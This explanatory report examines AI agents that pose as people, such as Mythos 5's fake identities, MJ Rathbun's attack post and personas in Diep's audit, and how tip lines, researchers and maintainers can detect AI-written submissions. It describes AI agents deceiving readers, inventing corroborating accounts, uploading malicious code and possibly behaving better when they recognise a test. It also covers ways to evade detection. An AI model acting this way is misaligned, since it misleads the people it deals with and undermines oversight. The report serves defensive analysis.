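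Anthropic published its own study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Improved training could explain it, or the newer models could be recognising that they are in a test. The disagreement matters for other incidents too, because reruns are the best tool for finding causes, and a model that recognises a rerun will give misleadingly good results.

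### Kai Gritun and MJ Rathbun

Finding out why an agent posed as a person is much harder outside a laboratory, as two agents from early 2026 show. Both offered code to open-source projects, but they differed in how open they were about being AIs.

Kai Gritun did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI, but it did by email. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that it introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent" in an email to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database. It offered to contribute and cited its accepted changes to OpenClaw, a program for running agents.

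The agent was able to disclose that it was an AI and had no consistent policy of hiding it, so its silence on GitHub must have had another cause. The operator might have written a frank template for emails and never thought about the profile, or might have wanted maintainers to judge the code before learning where it came from, which could be an innocent wish or a dishonest one. The agent might also have disclosed only when introducing itself, which a code change doesn't require. Telling these explanations apart would take the agent's instructions, because the public messages are consistent with all of them.

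Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that agents could use large numbers of contributions to build a reputation and prepare for later attacks. The concern is reasonable, but a possible use of such an account isn't evidence of what Kai Gritun's operator wanted. Using a human-sounding name without further explanation also differs from the case of Lena Brandt, whose stated job, country and independent review were all false.

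MJ Rathbun, which was open about being an AI agent, caused more trouble. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected its code, it published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. Its operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published the explanation in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog.

The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to keep a blog about its work, and supervised it very little after that. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack on Shambaugh drew complaints, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional".

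The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. However, the operator's statement includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator almost certainly left out a "not", since the sentence makes no sense beside the others. An investigator who could reach the operator should still ask, because the missing word changes a denial into an admission.

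The agent also had a file describing its personality, which OpenClaw calls a soul document. The file described the agent as "not a chatbot" but a "scientific programming God", and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. It didn't claim that the agent was human, give it a human name, career or life history, or instruct it to hide what it was. The file may well have encouraged the attack, and it evidently didn't stop the agent from identifying itself as an AI.

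Even with the soul document, it is hard to tell who wrote the instructions in it. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added or changed. An investigator needs the version the agent had at the time of the incident, and a record of earlier edits if one exists. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a complete record of the agent's activity.

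Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. As evidence for the first possibility, he cited 59 hours of continuous activity, posts that came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and a style quite unlike the operator's. However, the operator was anonymous, had a reason to play down their own part, and produced no logs beyond what was already visible on GitHub. The estimates are the judgement of one careful person who was also the victim, but he lists the evidence for each possibility, so readers can dispute specific points.

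### Testing a professional persona by itself

All these cases have several causes that are hard to separate. Diep (2025, revised 2026) isolated one of them in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* by giving models a human profession and asking where their expertise came from. The audit covered 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Diep tested each model under six sets of instructions. Four assigned the model a human profession, one called it an AI assistant, and one was empty. In each conversation, Diep asked four questions in a fixed order, about how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were, and how it could justify its way of forming beliefs. Diep never directly asked the model whether it was an AI. Diep ran 50 conversations for each combination of model and instructions, which produced 19,200 answers.

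Another AI model then judged whether the model that wrote each answer had acknowledged being an AI, for example by mentioning its training or denying that it had human experience. Diep's labels agreed with the judge's on 168 of 177 answers.

| Instructions | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
| --- | --- |
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| None | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
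| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

Across the four professions, the average was 36.2 per cent. On the first question alone, the gap was proportionally wider, with 35.4 per cent for the financial adviser and 3.8 per cent for the neurosurgeon. In one conversation, a model recounted medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. Its instructions had given it the 25 years of experience, but it seems to have added the residency and the operations itself.

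Diep used only one wording for each profession, and the wordings differed in more than the job, so the results don't show that models are more honest as financial advisers than as neurosurgeons. The neurosurgeon was renowned and had worked at top medical centres, while the adviser had only helped hundreds of clients. A more impressive biography may make a model less likely to admit that it is an AI.

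How often a model acknowledged being an AI depended much more on which model it was than on its size. Averaged over the professions, one model did so in 2.8 per cent of answers and another in 74.2 per cent. Among models with 10 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the rates differed by as much as 57 percentage points. Knowing which model gave an answer improved the statistical fit by 0.380 on an adjusted scale that runs up to 1, compared with 0.012 for knowing its size.

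In a separate experiment with 12,800 answers, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and varied the instructions. With the original wording, the models acknowledged being AI in 22.7 per cent of answers. Telling them to always prioritise honesty raised this only to 26.2 per cent, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 per cent. So most of these models could step out of the role, but a general instruction to be honest didn't make it clear that they should.

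Permission did not always help, though. Its effect on the rate of acknowledgement ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another, and a third of all answers still contained no acknowledgement. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12.4 per cent. That fits the idea that a fictional frame encourages a model to stay in character, even when asked where its knowledge comes from.

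A patient who asks a medical service how it knows something is asking for a reason to believe the answer. Diep argues that in such settings the system should make clear which parts of its self-description are fictional. One objection is that the models were only following Diep's instructions, which assigned them a human career, much as an actor might be told to play a surgeon. But the actor's audience knows that it is watching a play.

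The audit is good evidence that a persona in the instructions can be enough to make a model pose as a person, even without a hard goal or an adversary. It doesn't explain Lena Brandt, because AISI's instructions contained no such persona. It is also weak evidence about agents in general, because Diep tested open-weight models in conversation, without tools, and used questions that invited them to discuss their origins, which web forms and code reviews rarely do.

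Diep counted an answer as an acknowledgement even if the model went on talking like a surgeon, so the share of answers that would have left a reader correctly informed may be lower than the share counted as acknowledgements. But some answers without an acknowledgement may have contained no invented experience.

### What transcripts can and cannot prove about intent

A transcript is good evidence of what the operator asked for, what the agent had read by a given moment, and what it wrote before it acted. This can settle some disputes. If the full instructions contain no persona, the operator didn't ask for one there. If the agent tried three honest approaches and invented a colleague after the third failed, the difficulty of the task is a plausible explanation.

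It is much harder to establish what a model believed, because its written reasoning is also text that it generated. Models don't write down everything that affects their output, and what they do write can justify something they were going to do anyway.

In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and regretted having relied solely on "what Claude said it believed". It based the change on experiments with a run in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public software library while insisting that it was in a simulation.

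Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had seen during the run, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its actions. The model was therefore capable of recognising the evidence, but in the middle of the task it mostly took the results as signs that the system was not real.

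Next, Anthropic edited the transcript at the point just before the model committed to the upload. When signs of a real system were added, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. It went ahead with actions outside the test in about 45 per cent of reruns with or without these signs.

When Anthropic added an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned the planned upload in every rerun, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So a belief that the setting was fictional may have played some part, but if so, ordinary evidence could not shift it.

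Asking the model afterwards is of limited help. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers, but this rose to 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but those tools can also produce false explanations.

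Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. It deserves more weight when it predicts what the agent does next, especially if a separate record confirms it. The plan to delay Lena Brandt's comment meets that standard, because the agent posted the comment to support its own denial and then thanked the account for its independence. Whatever went on inside the model, the plan was to make the reader mistake one author for two. The remarks about simulated developers deserve less weight, because in AISI's experiments the model often attacked even where it would say, if asked, that the people were real.

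The same test would help check Anthropic's tentative explanation that Claude was only producing example content when it wrote the Philadelphia tip. If that is right, Claude should stop before pressing the submit button in most reruns with a plain notice on the page that detectives read every message. If it submits the tip anyway, the explanation is doubtful, however often the word "example" appears in its reasoning.

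## How well people and software can tell an AI poster from a human

Recipients rarely see a transcript, so they have to judge from the submission, perhaps an address to reply to, and their own sense of what people sound like. That sense is very unreliable in short exchanges with strangers. Software can do better, but mostly under conditions that tip lines seldom meet.

### Picking the human

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this test with 126 students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. An interrogator guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person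 half the time.

| Machine | Games in which the interrogator picked it as the human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, the models mostly failed to convince the interrogator that they were human, even though they were instructed to. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models may be worse at figuring out "what it would take to appear human-like" than at doing it. This is somewhat reassuring about agents that nobody told to pose as people, but less so now that an agent has invented Lena Brandt on its own.

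Jones and Bergen repeated the test with another 205 people and a fixed 15 minutes. Interrogators again judged Llama to be the human 56 per cent of the time. They chose GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had retired the older model, 59 per cent of the time. Even with three times as long, interrogators were wrong more often than right, but the change of model makes it hard to say whether the extra time helped them a little.

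In half the games in the five-minute tests, interrogators asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, probably because the models' training text is full of people describing them. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore its previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may have been better at the game to begin with.

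*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that tests like this are short, use only text and pair strangers, so they measure whether a machine resembles some person or other. Passing as a particular person is harder. The distinction hardly matters for a tip line, since the police don't know the tipster, but matters a great deal for a clinic that has treated the same patient for years.

### When nobody mentions AI

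Those interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, but people reading tips or reviews usually get no such warning. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people from Prolific into groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. The groups ranked equipment for surviving a plane crash in winter, debated whom a driverless car should spare, or made up a film plot. Some groups contained one or two AI agents, and the participants did not know this was possible until afterwards, when each judged both teammates.

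| Teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agent (685 judgements) | 217 (32%) | 358 (52%) | 110 (16%) |
| Human (887 judgements) | 245 (28%) | 495 (56%) | 147 (17%) |

Participants suspected real people of being AI almost as often as they suspected the agents. Of their 1,315 definite judgements, 712 (54 per cent) were correct, compared with the 56 per cent they would have got right by answering "human" every time.

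The agents were instructed to mention everyday human experiences in at least a fifth of their messages, make small spelling mistakes, and deny being an AI if asked. False claims of first-hand experience were therefore part of the disguise. Agents without such instructions might be easier to spot, so the result applies best to agents set up to deceive.

The conversations contained enough information to identify the agents. A statistical model that used word choice, tone and timing picked out the agent in 95.3 per cent of groups with two humans and one AI, compared with the third expected from guessing. It was just as accurate without timing. Participants judged teammates by how fast, fluent or scripted they seemed, which had little to do with who was an AI.

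That figure is impressive, but the model had three advantages that a police department with one anonymous tip would lack. Yan and colleagues tested it on groups they had left out when fitting it, but the agents in those groups ran on the same instructions as those in the groups used for fitting. The model also had about ten messages from each speaker, and the calculation assumed that exactly one of the three speakers was an AI.

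### Pupils who asked about the wall

Middle-school pupils did much better in a game that Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting AI Impostors*. At a summer camp, small teams chatted anonymously with an equal number of AI doubles, each imitating one of the players. After every 100-second round, the pupils voted on whom to remove. They cast 79.3 per cent of their votes against AIs on the first day and 86.7 per cent on the second, although the doubles had more information about the pupils by then.

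These figures somewhat overstate the pupils' skill. With three pupils and three AI doubles, a pupil who voted at random for one of the others would pick an AI 60 per cent of the time. Each pupil could also recognise their own double without any skill, because it claimed to be them. The improvement between the two days might also be due to chance (p = 0.10), though a more detailed analysis of the 215 votes showed a clearer effect.

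The change in the pupils' methods is more useful than the score. Among the messages Schumacher and colleagues compared, the share that exploited what the AI couldn't know rose from 3.0 to 15.4 per cent. One pupil typed, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" and also asked how many people were in the chat, and the AI counted all six players. Such questions work because the human players are all in the same room and know the answer. For the same reason, asking a follow-up question about something checkable works better than judging by style.

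### Why "I" and "my daughter" sound human

People were already bad at telling AI writing from human writing when models were much weaker. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether 7,600 self-descriptions from job applications, dating sites and room-rental host profiles were written by people or by language models of the GPT-3 generation. In the three main experiments, participants got 50 to 52 per cent right. Paying them for correct answers didn't help, nor did telling them after each judgement whether they were right.

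The readers tended to make the same mistakes, though, so they weren't just guessing. They took first-person speech, talk of family and a focus on past events as signs of a human author, but none of these was reliably more common in the human texts. When the researchers selected AI texts for the features that readers trusted, readers judged 65.7 per cent of those texts human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the texts that people had written.

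Readers often take personal details as a sign of a human author because, until recently, anyone who wrote about a daughter's first day at school was a person, even if the daughter was invented. Readers respond to the words "I recall seeing" in the same way, though an AI agent can generate them as easily as any others.

Later work suggests that AI posters have become harder to detect. In 2022, readers could have reached 58.8 per cent accuracy by looking only for nonsense and repetition, faults that are now much rarer. Grammatical errors were then a sign of a human writer, although participants tended to take them as a sign of AI. By 2026, the agents in the group discussions were making spelling mistakes as instructed, so typos are no longer a reliable sign of a human writer.

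### A survey respondent with a consistent life

A reader with several answers from the same person can check whether the answers are consistent. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passes this check at low cost.

The program first picks an age, gender, race, education, income and home state at random. For every question, it sends this profile and all the earlier questions and answers to a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini. It then waits about as long as a person with that education would take to read the question, and types the answer key by key, with typos and corrections.

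The model invents details of the respondent's life that are not in the profile as it answers questions. In one run, the profile gave the respondent's age as 88, and the model added that she was a grandmother who had had three children. When another question asked about time spent at children's sporting events, the model answered "none" because her children had grown up. Across many runs, reported rent rose with income, and the number of bathrooms rose with rent.

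The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention-check trials, which use questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. It was less convincing on other questions. It correctly named 74.8 per cent of the US state capitals, more than most people can, and it never agreed with two of the statements on a scale measuring a taste for chaos.

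Investigators value a consistent story partly because a liar has to remember what he said and work out what follows from it. Westwood's agent stays consistent because a program sends it the earlier answers along with the next question. Consistency is therefore much weaker evidence that somebody lived through the events.

Failing to detect an AI is a particular problem when the question is about personal experience. Aung (2026) notes in *Generative AI and the changing meaning of survey responses* that survey research assumes answers reflect the respondents' own knowledge and experience. If a survey asks how bad the pain was after an operation, the researcher usually has nothing to check the answer against, so a believable answer from an invented patient is averaged in with the real ones.

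Some survey researchers thought Westwood had overstated the danger. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that completing one questionnaire is far easier than joining a commercial panel and staying on it, because the better panels track identities, devices and behaviour over time. They also objected that Westwood had withheld the code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and one of the researchers works for Prolific, but their point about panels is good.

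### Tests that watch the typing

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how common such agents are. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in front of a research assistant, and kept the five that few people but many agents failed. The best test was based on typing rhythm and pasting. Others used questions that a machine answers suspiciously well, and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read.

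Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed any of the five tests, while every agent working alone on an improved version of Westwood's instructions failed at least one. On seven survey platforms, the share of respondents who failed ranged from 6.0 per cent at Prolific to 41.0 per cent in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. So Rothschild and colleagues were right that some platforms are in decent shape, but contamination seems to be a serious problem on others.

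One agent passed all four of the tests that its designer tried to beat. The designer had full knowledge of the tests and could practise on the survey, but left the fifth test, a version of reCAPTCHA, alone to avoid breaking web browsers' terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. At that cost it would lose money on the survey, but six dollars would be cheap for someone who wants to send the police after a neighbour.

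The five tests rely on how a respondent uses the page, so the owner of a web form could adapt some of them, but they don't help someone who receives an email.

### How text detectors work

A recipient who has only the text can run it through an AI-text detector. Most detectors are statistical classifiers, which are programs trained on many texts labelled "human" or "AI" until they find a combination of features that separates the two. Some mainly measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, because AI text tends to be more predictable. The detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the threshold for flagging it. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

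Detectors that rely on predictability can mistake human writing for AI text. Liang and colleagues, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), ran 91 essays from an English test for foreign students through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent as AI-written. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in common patterns. So do people filling in official forms, who write predictable sentences such as "I may have information regarding this case".

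Short texts are also hard to judge because they contain less evidence. In January 2023, OpenAI released a classifier that caught 26 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. The company warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, and a tip of three short sentences has only about 200. OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July.

Detectors have since improved a great deal. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates near zero, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that "humanizer" software had reworded. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy.

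This is good evidence that some detectors now work on short texts. It is weaker evidence about tips, because a detector's error rate on one kind of writing may not hold for another, and honest people who send tips use the same few stock phrases as everyone else. A police department could measure the error rate on tips by running a detector on those it received before 2022, when almost nobody had an AI to write them. It would still have to check separately how well the detector works on tips from people writing in a second language.

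Editing also makes detection harder. In a 2023 experiment by Krishna and colleagues, automatic paraphrasing cut the share of AI texts that one detector caught from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent, with the false-positive rate held at 1 per cent. Newer detectors are better at catching text reworded by software. But if a witness drafts a statement and an AI edits it, or an AI drafts it and the witness edits it, neither "human" nor "AI" describes the result well, and no detector can determine which label is right.

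### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal that the developer of a model puts into its text on purpose. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a program uses the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and then nudges the model towards green words. The division changes with every word, so readers notice nothing. Someone who knows the rule for making the lists can count the green words. (Models actually work with pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

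If half the vocabulary is green, a text of T words by a human should contain about T/2 green words, give or take a standard deviation of √T/2. The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count G lies above that:

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

If the nudge makes 70 per cent of a model's words green, a 400-word text by the model has 280 green words, where a human's would have about 200. That gives a z of 8, which practically never happens by chance. A 40-word tip by the model has 28 green words, where a human's would have about 20, so z is only 2.5. Roughly one human tip in 120 would have at least 28 green words by chance.

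Results for real tips would probably be worse, because tips use stock phrases in which few words fit. After "if this information is", for example, a slight bias toward other words won't make the model replace "relevant" with something odd.

Watermarks have the advantage of treating people who write without AI equally, however good their English is. But a watermark works only if the developer has built it in, as Google has for Gemini, and the recipient has access to a program that can read it. Heavy rewording can remove it, and anyone planning to deceive can pick a model without one. The absence of a watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a person wrote the text.

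### The base-rate calculation

A small error rate can still mean that a large share of the flagged submissions are genuine. As an illustration, suppose a tip line receives 1,000 submissions, 20 of them fabricated by an AI. A detector catches 90 per cent of the fabricated submissions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones. It would flag 18 fabricated submissions and about 10 genuine ones, so about 35 per cent of the flagged submissions would be genuine.

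The detector flags 18 of the 20 fabricated submissions and about 10 of the 980 genuine ones, so 65 per cent of the about 28 flagged submissions are fabricated. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Fabricated, out of 1,000 | False-positive rate | Fabricated and flagged | Genuine but flagged | Share of flagged that is fabricated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 65% |
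| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

If b is the base rate of fabricated submissions, c the share of them that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged submissions that are fabricated is bc / (bc + (1 − b)f). With 20 fabrications in 1,000 submissions, 65 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. With only two, an officer who treated every flag from the same detector as proof would be wrong more than five times out of six.

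A survey respondent who fails the tests is much more likely to be an agent on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. If 2.4 per cent of genuine respondents fail on either platform and every agent fails, then about 40 of the 41 respondents who failed on Mechanical Turk were agents, compared with about 7 of the 12 on Prolific. These estimates are rough, because the 2.4 per cent is based on only five people who failed, and people at home may paste text or look up answers when they wouldn't in front of a research assistant.

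The calculation so far also overstates how well text detectors work, because it treats every genuine submission as human writing. Many honest people now write with an AI. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3 per cent of respondents said they had used one for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though people also copy and paste for reasons other than using an AI.

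Suppose that 100 of the 980 genuine tips come from real witnesses who had an AI help with the wording. The detector flags 90 of these, about 9 of the other 880 genuine tips, and 18 fabrications as before. Now only 15 per cent of the flagged tips are fabricated. Even a perfect detector of AI wording would raise this only to 17 per cent, because it would flag all 100 genuine tips with AI wording along with all 20 fabrications.

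### What to do with a score

A tip line's staff can reasonably use a detector's scores to decide which submissions to read first, or which senders to question before acting on what they wrote. Scores can also reveal changes across many submissions. If a detector normally flags 1 per cent of submissions and flags 8 per cent one week, something has probably changed, even if nobody can tell which of the flagged tips are false.

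A detector's flag can't by itself justify deleting a tip, accusing the sender or telling a court that a witness doesn't exist. In the illustrative case with 20 fabrications and a 1 per cent false positive rate, deleting every flagged tip would remove 18 invented tips and about 10 real ones, and one of those 10 might be from the only person who saw the car. The real tips deleted would probably include a disproportionate number from people who write in a second language or need help with forms.

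A low AI-detection score doesn't show that a post is true, either. In the same case, two fabrications were not flagged, and detectors also don't flag lies that people write without AI.

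## Checking a submission that claims first-hand knowledge

Neither a reader's impression of the writing nor an AI detector can establish whether a claim is true, so recipients have to check the claim itself. Sometimes they can do this without trusting the sender. In The Journal's *Behind the scenes of sorting tips in cases like Nancy Guthrie's disappearance* (2026), a retired Detroit detective recalls a woman who saw footage from a petrol station on television and told police that the man in it was her uncle. Once the detectives had a name, they could compare the man with the footage and hardly needed to rely on her word, so the same tip from an AI agent would have been just as useful.

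Checking a claim is harder when the message contains nothing the recipient can look up, as with "I saw him near the house that night". Police, journalists, forum moderators and software maintainers can use the steps below for such messages, and can stop once further checking wouldn't change what they do.

### Keep the message as it arrived

Before replying, the person checking should save the message, the original attachments, the time it arrived and any technical information the system recorded, such as an email's headers, which list the computers it passed through. A sender who notices the check may start deleting things. The Mythos 5 agent rewrote its posts after Demir's warning. Spam is worth keeping for a while too. Fortune reported that the Philadelphia police found the July tip in October because their website still had it, marked as spam.

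This information rarely identifies the sender. An IP address in a data centre could come from an AI agent or from a frightened employee using a service that hides their location. A tip line that promises anonymity also shouldn't log IP addresses to catch AI agents, because a court or a hacker might obtain the log.

### Take out what anyone could look up

The next step is to strike out every detail the sender could have found in the news, in public records or on the page with the form. Only the remaining details depend on the sender having been there.

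The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000). An anonymous caller had told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found him there in the plaid shirt, searched him and found a gun. The Court unanimously held that the search was unlawful. Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt, so an accurate description didn't show that the caller knew about the gun. The caller was right about the gun, but the officers had no good reason to believe that before the search.

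This step can fail because the sender may have searched more thoroughly than the recipient. An agent can read years of local news, court filings and relatives' posts in a few minutes, so a detail that a busy officer assumes is private may be public. Genuine witnesses also read the news, so a tip that mostly repeats it can still come from one of them.

### Withheld details

Police often withhold a few facts about a crime from the public so they can test confessions and tips. Someone who knows the victim was wearing only one glove was probably at the scene, or talked to someone who was.

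A model that has read only the public page has to guess about the glove. It will tend to guess something typical, so an odd detail makes a better test than an ordinary one. Most American homicides involve guns, for example, so anyone who guesses that the victim was shot will probably be right.

Suppose a detective puts the odds that a sender was at the scene at 1 to 50. A real witness would name the weapon correctly 90 per cent of the time and a guesser 60 per cent, so a correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The chance that the sender was there is still only about 3 per cent. A real witness might mention the missing glove 60 per cent of the time, and a guesser once in 200 attempts. Mentioning it therefore multiplies the original odds by 0.6/0.005, or 120, which raises the chance to about 71 per cent.

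That calculation assumes one attempt. If someone sends 200 tips, each with a fresh guess that has a 1 in 200 chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 63 per cent. Sending 200 tips used to be a lot of work, but an agent can do it overnight. An investigator who gets a correct answer should therefore check how many wrong answers came in with it.

Withheld details can also leak. *The Substance of False Confessions* (2010), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, examined 40 confessions by people whom DNA tests later cleared. In 38 of them, the innocent person had reportedly given details that matched the crime, often ones that police said only the culprit could know. Garrett concluded that police had probably disclosed the details during questioning. An email that asks "Was she missing a glove?" also gives the detail away, so it is safer to ask "What was she wearing?"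 Even telling a sender that an answer was wrong helps them with the next guess.

It is also unfair to expect a witness to know everything. A neighbour who saw a man running two streets away has no reason to know about a glove.

A software maintainer can create a withheld detail on the spot by picking a random input and asking the person who reported a bug to run the program on it and send the result. An agent that runs the program will pass, as it should. The test doesn't work if a model can work out the result from the code without running anything.

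### Compare the rest with the record

An officer with the web page open could have found in a minute that the Philadelphia tip referred to a description that wasn't there.

Most contradictions between an account and the record are only weak evidence of fabrication, because honest witnesses often get things wrong. A contradiction matters more when someone who had been there would be unlikely to make that mistake. A witness might misremember a blue car as green, but a nurse is unlikely to misremember which floor her ward is on. The record may also be wrong, or belong to a company that the witness is accusing. A vague message will pass this step easily because it contains almost nothing that a record could contradict.

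### Ask for specifics through another channel

The recipient should choose how to contact the person who sent the submission. To check that a doctor exists, for example, the recipient should call the hospital on the number from its own website, not the one in the email. The recipient should then ask open questions about things that a person in that position would have noticed without thinking them important.

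A genuine witness can usually add details when asked. Laura Gargano, a neighbour in the Guthrie case, told the authorities that a nearby rental house had recently emptied. "I noticed the cars were gone," she told the Associated Press, adding that it could have been a coincidence. She could presumably have described the cars, and the police could have checked her description with the landlord.

Fluent and consistent answers are weak evidence that a person wrote them, as Westwood's survey agent showed, and synthetic voices and video now make a call poor evidence that the other party is human. Follow-up questions are useful for getting facts that the recipient can check elsewhere. But checking can expose a source, since calling an employer to confirm that a whistleblower works there may reveal who the whistleblower is.

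### Look for independent support

Agreement among several people is good evidence only if they are independent, which miraholt31 and Lena Brandt were not. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called Mythos 5's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

It helps to ask how each supporter learned of the matter and whether anyone the recipient already trusts has dealt with that supporter. The age of an account is weaker evidence, because honest people also open new accounts and old ones can be bought. Physical and electronic records, such as doorbell camera footage or a receipt, are usually better evidence than statements from more supporters. For code, the best check is to run it, as Demir did.

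A lack of independent support counts against a claim only if you would expect that support to exist. Some true claims will never have any, because only one person was there.

### Decide what the claim is good enough for

A recipient can keep a message without believing it, because evidence that is too weak for one purpose may be strong enough for another.

| What the recipient might do | Reasonable minimum |
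| --- | --- |
| Look at a public register or at camera footage already on file | The message is specific enough to act on |
| Spend a day of an investigator's time | Something in it isn't public, and nothing in it is impossible |
| Question or name a suspect, or publish an accusation | Support that didn't come through the sender |
| Accept a code change | The maintainer's own reading and testing, whoever vouches for it |

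Vague messages are worth storing even when nobody can act on them yet. Roberto Villaseñor, a former Tucson police chief, told the Associated Press that he had seen "simpler and less detailed information" help find someone.

First-hand claims are hardest to check on forums for patients or parents, because moderators have no record to consult of what an operation felt like. They can remove accounts caught inventing things and ask members not to treat one stranger's story as medical evidence, but they often can't do much more.

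### The food-delivery whistleblower

In early January 2026, a Reddit user called Trowaway_whistleblow posted as a software engineer about to leave a large food-delivery company, which the post didn't name. The user claimed that the company slowed down standard orders to make priority ones look fast, gave drivers a "desperation score", and hid well-paid orders from drivers who would accept bad ones. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reported that the post got more than 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and 36 million views on X, and that DoorDash's chief executive publicly denied it was about his company. Jones's *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (2026) reported that some news outlets had lent the accusations credibility.

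Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, writes in its article *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* that he wanted the story to be true. It resembled scandals that were already public. DoorDash had taken drivers' tips, and Uber had used a secret tool called Greyball to evade law enforcement. Those scandals made the new accusations easier to believe, but they weren't evidence for them.

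Newton sent the user his contact details on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and got a reply nine minutes later. The sender's spelling was much worse in these messages than in the post, and Reddit users noticed the same difference in his replies to comments. This suggested that an AI had written or polished the post, but it was weak evidence that the post was false. Readers commenting on Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam* pointed out that a frightened employee might well use an AI to disguise his style. The Verge, a technology news site that Slashdot quotes, also ran the post through several detectors and chatbots. Five classed it as likely AI-generated, two detectors classed it as human, and ChatGPT gave no definite answer.

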